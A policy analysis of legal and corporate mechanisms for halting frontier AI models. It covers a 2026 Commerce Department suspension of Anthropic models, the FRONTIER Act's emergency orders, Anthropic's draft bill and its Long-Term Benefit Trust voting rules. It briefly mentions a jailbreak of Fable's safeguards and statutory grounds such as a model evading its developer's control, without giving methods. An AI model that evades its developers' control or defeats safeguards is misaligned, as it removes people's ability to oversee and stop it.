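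Whether the fix was impossible depends on what officials were demanding. Anthropic blocked Amazon's particular technique in less than three weeks, though the new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so Moussouris was right about the drawback. No developer can currently guarantee that a model will resist every jailbreak. Lutnick never published the standard he was applying, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether Anthropic had to block that one technique or all of them.

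Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the order. In February, the Defense Department had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis allows that the order may have reflected a real security concern or a disproportionate response.

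A short halt while officials checked Amazon's report would have been defensible, but eighteen days is much harder to defend because comparing Fable with other models should have taken a few days at most. On the public evidence, the halt was probably unjustified for most of its length.

### What it cost

Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Users could still turn to Anthropic's older models, so most had to use a worse model but did not lose access to AI altogether. Some businesses had built products on Fable, and their contracts gave them little help. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day suspension falls between the short outages that suppliers usually compensate with credits and the long ones that let a customer cancel. Foreign governments also lost a defensive tool, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)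 reports that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

The harm to the company is harder to measure. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that similar orders could follow and could seriously damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter. But Fable and Mythos were back on the first day of that quarter, so the halt is not an obvious cause.

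### Routes of appeal

Anthropic could have challenged the order in several ways, though only negotiation produced a result before 1 July.

| Route | Who decides | Likely time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Commerce secretary | No deadline | Mythos partly restored after 14 days, all controls lifted after 18 |
| License application | BIS and other agencies | Up to 90 days, or longer if the president decides | The June letter set out how to apply |
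| Appeal within BIS | The head of BIS | No fixed deadline | No reported decision |
| Lawsuit | Federal judge | Days or weeks for a temporary order, months for a ruling | A customer sued on 23 June |
| New law | Congress and the president | Months | Four House members sent questions on 18 June |

The 90-day limit for licenses comes from the general export regulations. Under the same regulations, appeals go to the head of BIS, who works for Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Lutnick had signed the order himself, so an appeal would have meant asking his subordinate to overrule him.

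A court was the only independent body that could have acted in time. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to block the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. A court had granted a preliminary injunction in the separate dispute over the Defense Department's designation, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. But a judge might have been slower to suspend this order, which officials defended as protection against cyberattacks, especially if the evidence was secret.

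Congress could do little more than ask for information. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans requested the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide. They gave Lutnick until 26 June to reply. To cancel the order by law, Congress would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

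### GPT-5.6 and licensing without a statute

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned to release them to everyone. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

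Officials issued no order to OpenAI, so a panel with the power to lift halts would have had nothing to vote on. OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing Anthropic, its main competitor, lose its best models.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the OpenAI case as evidence that officials were not merely singling out Anthropic. Adam Conner makes the fullest version of this argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, saying that the administration now decides which standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Congress has passed no law giving it that role, and an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing and promised a voluntary system for testing models before release. The administration reportedly completed that system in August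 but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026) notes that outsiders still do not know which models it covers.

Two cases are weak evidence of a system, and OpenAI described its limited release as a short-term step. But the arrangement may be worse than licensing, because an applicant for a license usually knows the criteria and can appeal a refusal. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants it to disclose its reasons, and wants courts and possibly Congress to be able to reverse the restriction. Officials could avoid those limits by using export law again, unless Congress made one statute the only way to order a halt.

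### What carries over to a training run

The June order stopped people from using two finished models, but it did not stop a training run. Export law applies less directly to training, because a developer that trains a model in the United States for its own use might not export anything. However, according to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign employee access to a model's parameters probably counts as releasing technology. An order that barred such employees from access could immediately remove many of the researchers from a training run.

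Halting a training run would also attract less attention than Fable's removal did. Fable's users noticed its absence at once, and outside experts could compare it with rival models that anyone could buy. A half-trained model has no customers, and only its developer can test it unless the law gives others access. A panel would therefore depend heavily on evidence from the two parties to the dispute, the developer and the official who ordered the halt.

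### What a two-thirds panel could have changed in 19 days

If a panel of nine had been able to lift the order with six votes, it could only have shortened the shutdown, because Anthropic turned the models off within hours. A vote on 19 June could have restored them 12 days early. If the panel had been given the 45 days that the Financial Stability Oversight Council has to decide on a petition, it could have taken until 27 July, nearly four weeks after the order ended.

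With its own technical staff or access to CAISI, the panel could probably have repeated Amazon's tests on Fable and its rivals within a week. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead such evaluations. CAISI is part of the department that ordered the halt, so its staff would need some protection to contradict the secretary.

Judging by the executives' letter, a panel of independent security experts would probably have produced six votes to lift the halt, although the people who sign such letters are not a random sample. Officials from the defense and intelligence agencies might have deferred to Lutnick, and four of them could have kept the models offline.

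The panel would have done better with the power to lift part of the order. Amazon's report concerned Fable's safeguards, so it revealed little about Mythos, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Members who were unsure about Fable could still have restored access to Mythos for the organizations defending hospitals or power grids.

An early vote would also have been risky, because Anthropic may not have finished the new classifier by 19 June. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks claimed, lifting the order that day would have put a vulnerable model back in public use. The panel could have made Fable's return conditional on the classifier, roughly as Lutnick did, but published the condition in the first week.

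## Bills that would let the US government halt the development of a model

When the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, it relied on export law, because no statute set out when officials could stop a dangerous model. Six weeks later, six members of the House introduced a bill that would set those conditions. It covers development as well as release, and it leaves the decision to one official, with no override. Anthropic has since circulated a draft that would require the government to persuade a judge first, and its chief executive has outlined a broader power, but none of these proposals is law.

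### The grounds for an emergency order

The lead sponsors of the House bill, the FRONTIER Act, are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Jay Obernolte (2026), it would give larger developers heavier duties, such as independent audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

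The bill defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. It must be foreseeable that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
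- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means the risk is "present or impending". These grounds are strict, like those Elbridge Gerry wanted for the governor's veto in 1779. The secretary could not halt a model just because it might put people out of work. Nor could he halt one for helping criminals commit a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, because no single incident would cause $1 billion in damage.

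The bill also excludes information that people could easily find from sources other than AI models. This exclusion might therefore be little help to a developer who argued, as Anthropic did in June, that rival models were just as dangerous.

An order can cover just part of a developer's work. The secretary could stop one use of a model, bar one group of users, or allow training to continue only with certain safeguards. This would make it easier to fit the restriction to the danger, although section 8 does not require the secretary to choose the mildest restriction that would work.

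### Whether the power reaches an unfinished run

The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, the calculations that chips perform. A training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations, spread evenly over 120 days, would pass that threshold on day 30. Before then, the secretary probably couldn't stop the run, even if early tests were alarming.

After day 30, the developer could still argue that the model had not yet been trained. The secretary would have a good answer, because the bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one. That wording, which the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats, would make little sense if no frontier model existed until training ended. But the developer could point to another part of the definition, which covers only models "made available or used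 in interstate or foreign commerce". Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding models still in training to the definition.

The requirement that the risk be imminent is a bigger obstacle. A half-trained model with no customers can still hurt people if it escapes, is stolen, or attacks something during a test. But an official who only expects the finished model to be dangerous in four months would struggle to call that risk imminent. Section 8 therefore suits an emergency during training much better than a forecast of what the training will produce.

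### One order, day by day

Every halt under the FRONTIER Act would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would bind the developer as soon as the developer received it.

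The timeline below assumes that the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing and that the secretary uses all the time allowed.

| Day | What happens | Can a court review the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must comply | No |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees | No |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing | No |
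| 40 | Deadline for the secretary's decision after the hearing | Only once a final order issues |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | Yes, if there is a final order |
| 55 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule, if the developer sues on day 45 | Yes |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it | Yes |

A developer could speed this up a little by asking for a hearing early, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the secretary's decision on the hearing. A developer that asks on day 1 should have a decision by day 31, and the order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order replaced it. If the secretary missed the decision deadline, he could not issue a final order until he had decided, and the provisional order would still lapse on day 45.

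For the hearing, the secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. That is much better than the verbal account Anthropic says it received in June. But the bill does not define adequate evidence, and the same secretary who stopped the run would either hear the case himself or choose the officer who did.

The developer could also ask the secretary to withdraw the order. The secretary would have 14 days to answer, so a developer that asked on day 0 could resume its run by day 14, well before the hearing deadline. The secretary must withdraw an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it, or once the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. After refusing a request, the secretary can reject later ones without much consideration unless they rest on new facts.

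### When a court can first act

No court could review a provisional order on ordinary grounds, such as weak evidence or a faulty test, until the secretary issued a final order. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 10 and the secretary decided on day 40, the first lawsuit on those grounds could come between day 40 and day 45. A developer that gave up its hearing might get to court sooner, because the secretary could issue a final order once the ten days for requesting a hearing had passed, but the secretary could also wait until day 45.

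If the secretary let the provisional order lapse without a final order, no ordinary review would take place. He could stop a training run for 45 days on poor evidence, and no judge would examine the evidence. For a nine-month run, that is a sixth of the schedule. Section 8 provides no compensation for the lost time.

The one exception is that a developer could argue at any time that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A claim that the secretary had misread a test result would probably not qualify.

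The best reason for keeping judges out at first is that an injunction could release a dangerous model before testing was finished. The time limits also make excluding judges less harsh than it would be for an order with no end date. But the bill could protect the public without excluding the court for so long. For example, it could let a judge examine the evidence in private after ten days and lift the order only if the secretary had no reasonable basis for it.

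After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The halt would continue during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge could set the order aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges usually ask whether an official considered the evidence and explained the decision reasonably, not whether they would have made the same decision, so a cautious but mistaken halt could well survive.

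### Final orders and renewals

A final order would need a written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary had published methods for assessing this kind of danger, his staff would also have to apply them to the case. This gives him a poor incentive, because he could avoid the requirement by publishing no methods.

A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point. The developer could challenge a renewal in court but would not get another hearing at the department.

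The secretary would have to renew the order every three months, or it would end and the developer could resume the run. Unlike the whaling moratorium, then, a halt could not continue through inaction. But the secretary might renew the order without looking hard at the evidence, because he would take the blame if he let it lapse and the model then caused a disaster.

The bill would also require materially different facts for a second provisional order against the same activity, so the secretary couldn't simply repeat a failed order. An override panel would need a similar rule.

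### Who could lift the order

The FRONTIER Act would provide no way to lift an order by vote. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but would appoint that under secretary and could ignore the advice. Congress would receive each order within three days and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. It could object or pass a bill to end the halt, but the president could veto the bill.

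Outside evaluators would have no vote either. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator with a government license. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The secretary could issue an order without a referral and lift one without the evaluator's agreement.

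This arrangement protects better against unjustified halts than against the wrongful lifting of justified ones. An unjustified halt would eventually lapse or reach a judge. The secretary could end a justified halt just by publishing written reasons and telling Congress within seven days. A secretary under pressure from the president or the industry could lift an order that every technical adviser wanted to keep.

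A panel with a two-thirds override would most naturally replace the hearing. The bill already provides for expert panels, but only to advise on the evaluators' licenses. Congress could let one of them hear the case and lift a provisional order by a two-thirds vote within, say, 14 days. That would give the developer an independent decision about four weeks earlier than a court could under the timeline above. The panel would have to act quickly because the order lapses on day 45, so a slower vote would have little effect.

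The public could also know too little to judge the decision. The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with some passages blacked out, but would not have to publish a provisional order while it was in force. A training run could therefore stop for six weeks with only the developer, the government and a few members of Congress knowing why.

### Copies, penalties and other laws

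Under the bill, an order to halt a model would also cover any model that the developer makes by changing the halted model's parameters, including through further training from a checkpoint, unless the order provides otherwise. If an order covered only one version, the developer could easily evade it by slightly adjusting the latest checkpoint and giving it a new name.

The order would also cover new models trained largely on the halted model's outputs. This closes another loophole, but it might also delay the halted model's successor, even if the successor did not share the fault, because developers often use one model to produce training material for the next.

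A developer that violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. That is large, but it is close to the minimum spending that puts a developer in the bill's top tier, which averages about $9 million a day over three years. A company that stood to lose a race might decide to pay the penalty. The criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a person who willfully broke an order would probably deter executives more.

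Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order that relied on another law. This would partly close the gap that critics of the June order complained about. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, could argue that the limit did not apply, and a company that agreed to an informal request, as OpenAI did in June, would be unlikely to sue.

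The limit could also affect a second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July after a cyber incident at OpenAI. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to state how the two powers fit together. Otherwise, a developer could argue that only the commerce secretary could stop it.

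### Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a judge

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes grounds much like those in the FRONTIER Act. A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

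The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds as Anthropic's proposal. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem, but that objection applies to any fixed threshold, since there are always cases just below it.

The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C. to block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the department would have to make its own detailed case, even if an independent evaluator had already found the danger. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

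If a court had to decide first, the model would stay in use when the judge was unsure, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an unsure secretary could keep it stopped for 45 days. Court review before a halt could prevent an unjustified one instead of only shortening it, but it would also delay a justified one. Judges can issue temporary orders within days in an emergency, but this judge might have to understand secret evidence about an unfamiliar model in that time, with the developer's lawyers disputing all of it.

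Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". One of his objections is that it would require the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not what harm could result from leaving the model alone. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since the department would have to prove it to win. Still, the instruction is one-sided, and adding one sentence could correct it.

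Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators would not need a license, could certify themselves, and could be paid by developers. He therefore expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This would also weaken the halting power, because evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, but an evaluator chosen for being undemanding might never find one.

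The draft would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a model's development. Nat Purser of AVERI, an auditing organization, argued that a federal law replacing state safety laws should at least be able to change over time, which the draft would not allow because the department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

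Hashim grants that the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" and reflected a framework the company had promoted since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

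The draft probably would not let anyone stop a training run. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) and TechSpot describe a power to block a model's release, and Stanciuc describes one over release or use. Yet according to TechSpot, the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's "development, deployment or internal use". If the court's power covers only release and use, the draft would take away other agencies' power to halt training on these grounds without giving it to anyone.

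### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved toward supporting a broader government power. In June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlined five principles for legislation under which the government could also stop individual training runs. He still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because, he argued, democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

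*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his wording, under which the government could block releases, internal use and training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". That test is much looser than an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would let an official halt training if they expect the finished model to be dangerous in four months. Developers would also have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model, so the government could learn of a problem before a run was far along.

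A loose test makes the procedure more important. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions, but he does not specify who would decide, what they would have to prove, or who could reverse the decision. His outline would allow either a two-thirds override or a process with no appeal.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any process could avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of measuring these risks is too weak. Lifland supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. Weak science would also make an override harder to obtain. If experts cannot agree about a model, a panel of them will often fall short of two-thirds, and the halt will stand even if it was wrong.

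Amodei also proposed a waiting period for models much more capable than earlier ones. A company could not use such a model to help improve future frontier models until perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing it. The purpose is to keep AI systems from building their successors so quickly that people can't follow what is happening.

The waiting period is an automatic halt that ends on a known date, so the company can plan around it. It would not stop all training, because the company could continue to develop its next model with older systems. Officials would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable. An agency could also extend the wait substantially. An override would then make sense, because an open-ended extension could cost a developer as much as an order to stop.

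Lifland's group modeled a waiting period that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement to a model. The group estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland considers the delay useful but too short, and would prefer direct limits on the computation that companies spend on AI research.

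### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and tests, but businesses that build many small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

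The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act than against a broader plan. The bill's expensive duties start only at $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and the heaviest start at $10 billion. But when a developer modifies an existing model, the bill also counts the computation used for the original. A small company that adapted a very large open model might fall under section 8, though it would not need the costly audits. Safety advocates would defend this because people can download such a model and remove its safeguards.

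In September, Sacks had argued that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability, the duty to pay for damage that a product causes, would avoid unjustified halts completely and give companies a reason to be careful before a regulator noticed anything. But it works poorly for the disasters that section 8 covers, because companies pay only after people have died, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company has.

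Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their availability on the EU market or withdraw them from it, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern access to the market, so they would give the Commission only indirect influence over a training run in another country.

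### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act is pending as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, with no further action. The AI Kill Switch Act has not become law either. No member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's draft, and Amodei's outline is an essay. VandeHei and Allen reported that, as of 2 December, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

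Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate. If Cohen is right, Congress will need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto and create a pause power.

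The table compares the proposals with the hypothetical two-thirds panel. Congress could also end a halt under any of them by passing a new law.

| Proposal | Who halts | Who must be persuaded first | Does the halt bind meanwhile? | When it ends | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce secretary | Nobody else | Yes, at once | After 45 days at most | The secretary, or a court on constitutional grounds only |
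| FRONTIER Act, final order | Commerce secretary | Nobody else | Yes, unless a judge suspends it | After 90 days, with unlimited renewals | The secretary or a federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge | No, unless the judge issues a temporary order | When the court decides | Presumably the same court or an appeals court |
| Amodei's power to block | The government, with no agency named | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
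| Amodei's waiting period | Nobody, because it is automatic | Nobody | Yes | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | Not specified |
| Two-thirds panel | One official | Nobody else | Yes, if the order takes effect at once | When the panel lifts it, or on a set date if it can lapse | Two-thirds of the panel |

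## When the developer holds the power to halt

No federal law yet sets out when officials can halt a training run, so the decision rests mostly with the developer. A chief executive can stop a run and start it again the next day. It is much less clear whether anyone else in the company can stop a run that the chief executive wants to continue, and who could then restart it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

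Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what other developers did.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development, but only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone.

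Anthropic took a similar position with investors that autumn. Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers do not, but will carry out the rest of its plan for slowing down only if the whole industry does the same.

The company's argument has some force. If Anthropic had stopped for three months, its customers could have moved to a rival, and the world might have been no safer. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, because a company gives up little by stopping when everyone else does. The new policy no longer binds the company in that case. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. A company that believes this will find it very hard to stop. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier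 AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented them.

The old promise also gave nobody outside management the authority to order a pause. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also a co-founder, approved decisions about training and release. The board could change the policy after consulting an outside trust, so the people who made the promise could withdraw it without a supermajority.

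### From the Trust to a training run

That outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is the closest existing match to a qualified veto inside an AI company. It has five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

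Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock that lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

Suppose the trustees learned of an alarming test result halfway through a training run, and the chief executive wanted to continue. The trustees could not order a halt themselves, but they could urge the directors to do so. If four of the seven directors voted to stop the run, the chief executive would have to comply. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected and hope that the new board voted differently. That might take days if they had candidates ready, and much longer otherwise.

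*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October, so the Trust apparently had no replacement ready. That left six directors, who could split three to three, and the company's charter let the chief executive break a tie. A halt could therefore have failed even if all three of the Trust's remaining directors had voted for it.

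The trustees would also have to find out about the test. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information. The Trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions, which according to loops include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

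Anthropic expects its board to make the most consequential decisions about powerful AI. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, said in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026) that he had not seen an explicit mandate to take a decision such as a risky release to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Requiring the committee's consent to begin or continue any large training run would give the Trust's directors much more control than they have now.

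### The votes that can change the Trust

When Anthropic announced the details of the Trust in 2023, it described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not give the size of the majority required. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later published the figures from the company's charter, which the site had obtained from the state of Delaware. Stockholders could meet the requirement either in one combined vote or in separate votes by three groups.

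| Requirement in the charter that AI Lab Watch obtained | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| *Or separate votes:* founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from an early investment round | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| *In either case:* directors | 75% | 75% |

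The combined vote left out non-voting stock and the Trust's own shares. Anthropic raised the thresholds over time because it expected to need corrections while the design was untested, and because it thought the stakes would grow as its models improved. A law on AI halts could also raise its threshold over time, allowing a majority override for a panel's first two years and requiring two-thirds once its members had a record to judge.

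The directors' vote may have been the hardest requirement to meet. On a board of seven, 75 percent means six directors. The Trust elects four of the seven, so the other three would need the support of three Trust-elected directors, and the trustees could remove a director who was about to support them. If that rule still applied, stockholders could hardly use the charter against a determined Trust.

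But the charter is only one of the documents that matter. The September 2026 version that loops examined had no provision for other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. loops presumes that the failsafe is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. According to Morley and colleagues, that agreement also allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough, to enforce the Trust's terms. In practice that probably means suing trustees who exceed their powers, which could restrain them without any vote.

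### What a threshold means when a few holders have most of the votes

Suppose 100 people each have one vote in a company, and changing the company's trust takes 85 votes. Any 16 of them can then block a change.

Now suppose that three investors have 40, 30 and 16 votes, and 14 small investors have one each. The three large investors have 86 votes between them, which meets the 85 percent threshold, so they can change the trust even if every small investor objects. Any one of the three can also block a change, because all the other investors together have at most 84 votes.

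If the threshold were 75 percent, the investor with 16 votes could no longer block a change alone. The two largest would need only five of the small investors.

Non-voting shares change the result again. If the investors with 30 and 16 votes held non-voting stock instead, only 54 votes would remain. The largest investor would have 74 percent of them while owning 40 percent of the company. Reaching 85 percent would take 46 votes, so that investor would need the support of six of the 14 small investors.

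Before it had seen the thresholds, AI Lab Watch worried that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might easily form a supermajority. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the two companies' stakes in Anthropic at 14.6 and 13.4 percent after the November 2026 share offering. But their shares carry no vote on general matters, so the concern now applies mainly to other holders. The shares would generally gain votes if Amazon or Google sold them to an unaffiliated buyer.

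### What the share offering changed

Before the offering, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its seven co-founders collective control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. A company that the co-founders own now holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, which new stock cannot dilute. All the ordinary shares, including those the public bought, have the other 49.9 percent. The co-founders can therefore choose the three directors that the Trust does not choose.

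If changing the Trust still requires 85 percent of the general vote, nobody can do it without the co-founders' share. The co-founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 percent of the ordinary votes, some of which they already hold. But Anthropic has rewritten its charter since AI Lab Watch published the thresholds, so the 85 percent figure may be out of date.

Employees also received a new class of stock, which carries votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the override has moved from outside investors to the people who run the company and build its models. The chief executive could order a training run, hear the Trust's directors object, and then help vote away the Trust's powers.

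The co-founders might not vote as a block, however. Lichtenberg explains that if most of them cannot agree, their share of the vote splits in the same proportions as the ordinary votes. That share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three co-founders in it for 90 days. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock, which reduces their financial reason to oppose a halt but not their wish to stay ahead of rivals. Employees could be more cautious than investors because some joined for Anthropic's safety work, but many also hold its stock.

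This override is more drastic than a panel's vote to restart one training run because it could permanently remove the Trust's powers, much as New York's convention abolished the Council of Revision. Some people who wanted a particular halt lifted might refuse to strip the Trust of its powers. If the Trust did lose them, the next halt would have less protection.

### Protection against bad trustees

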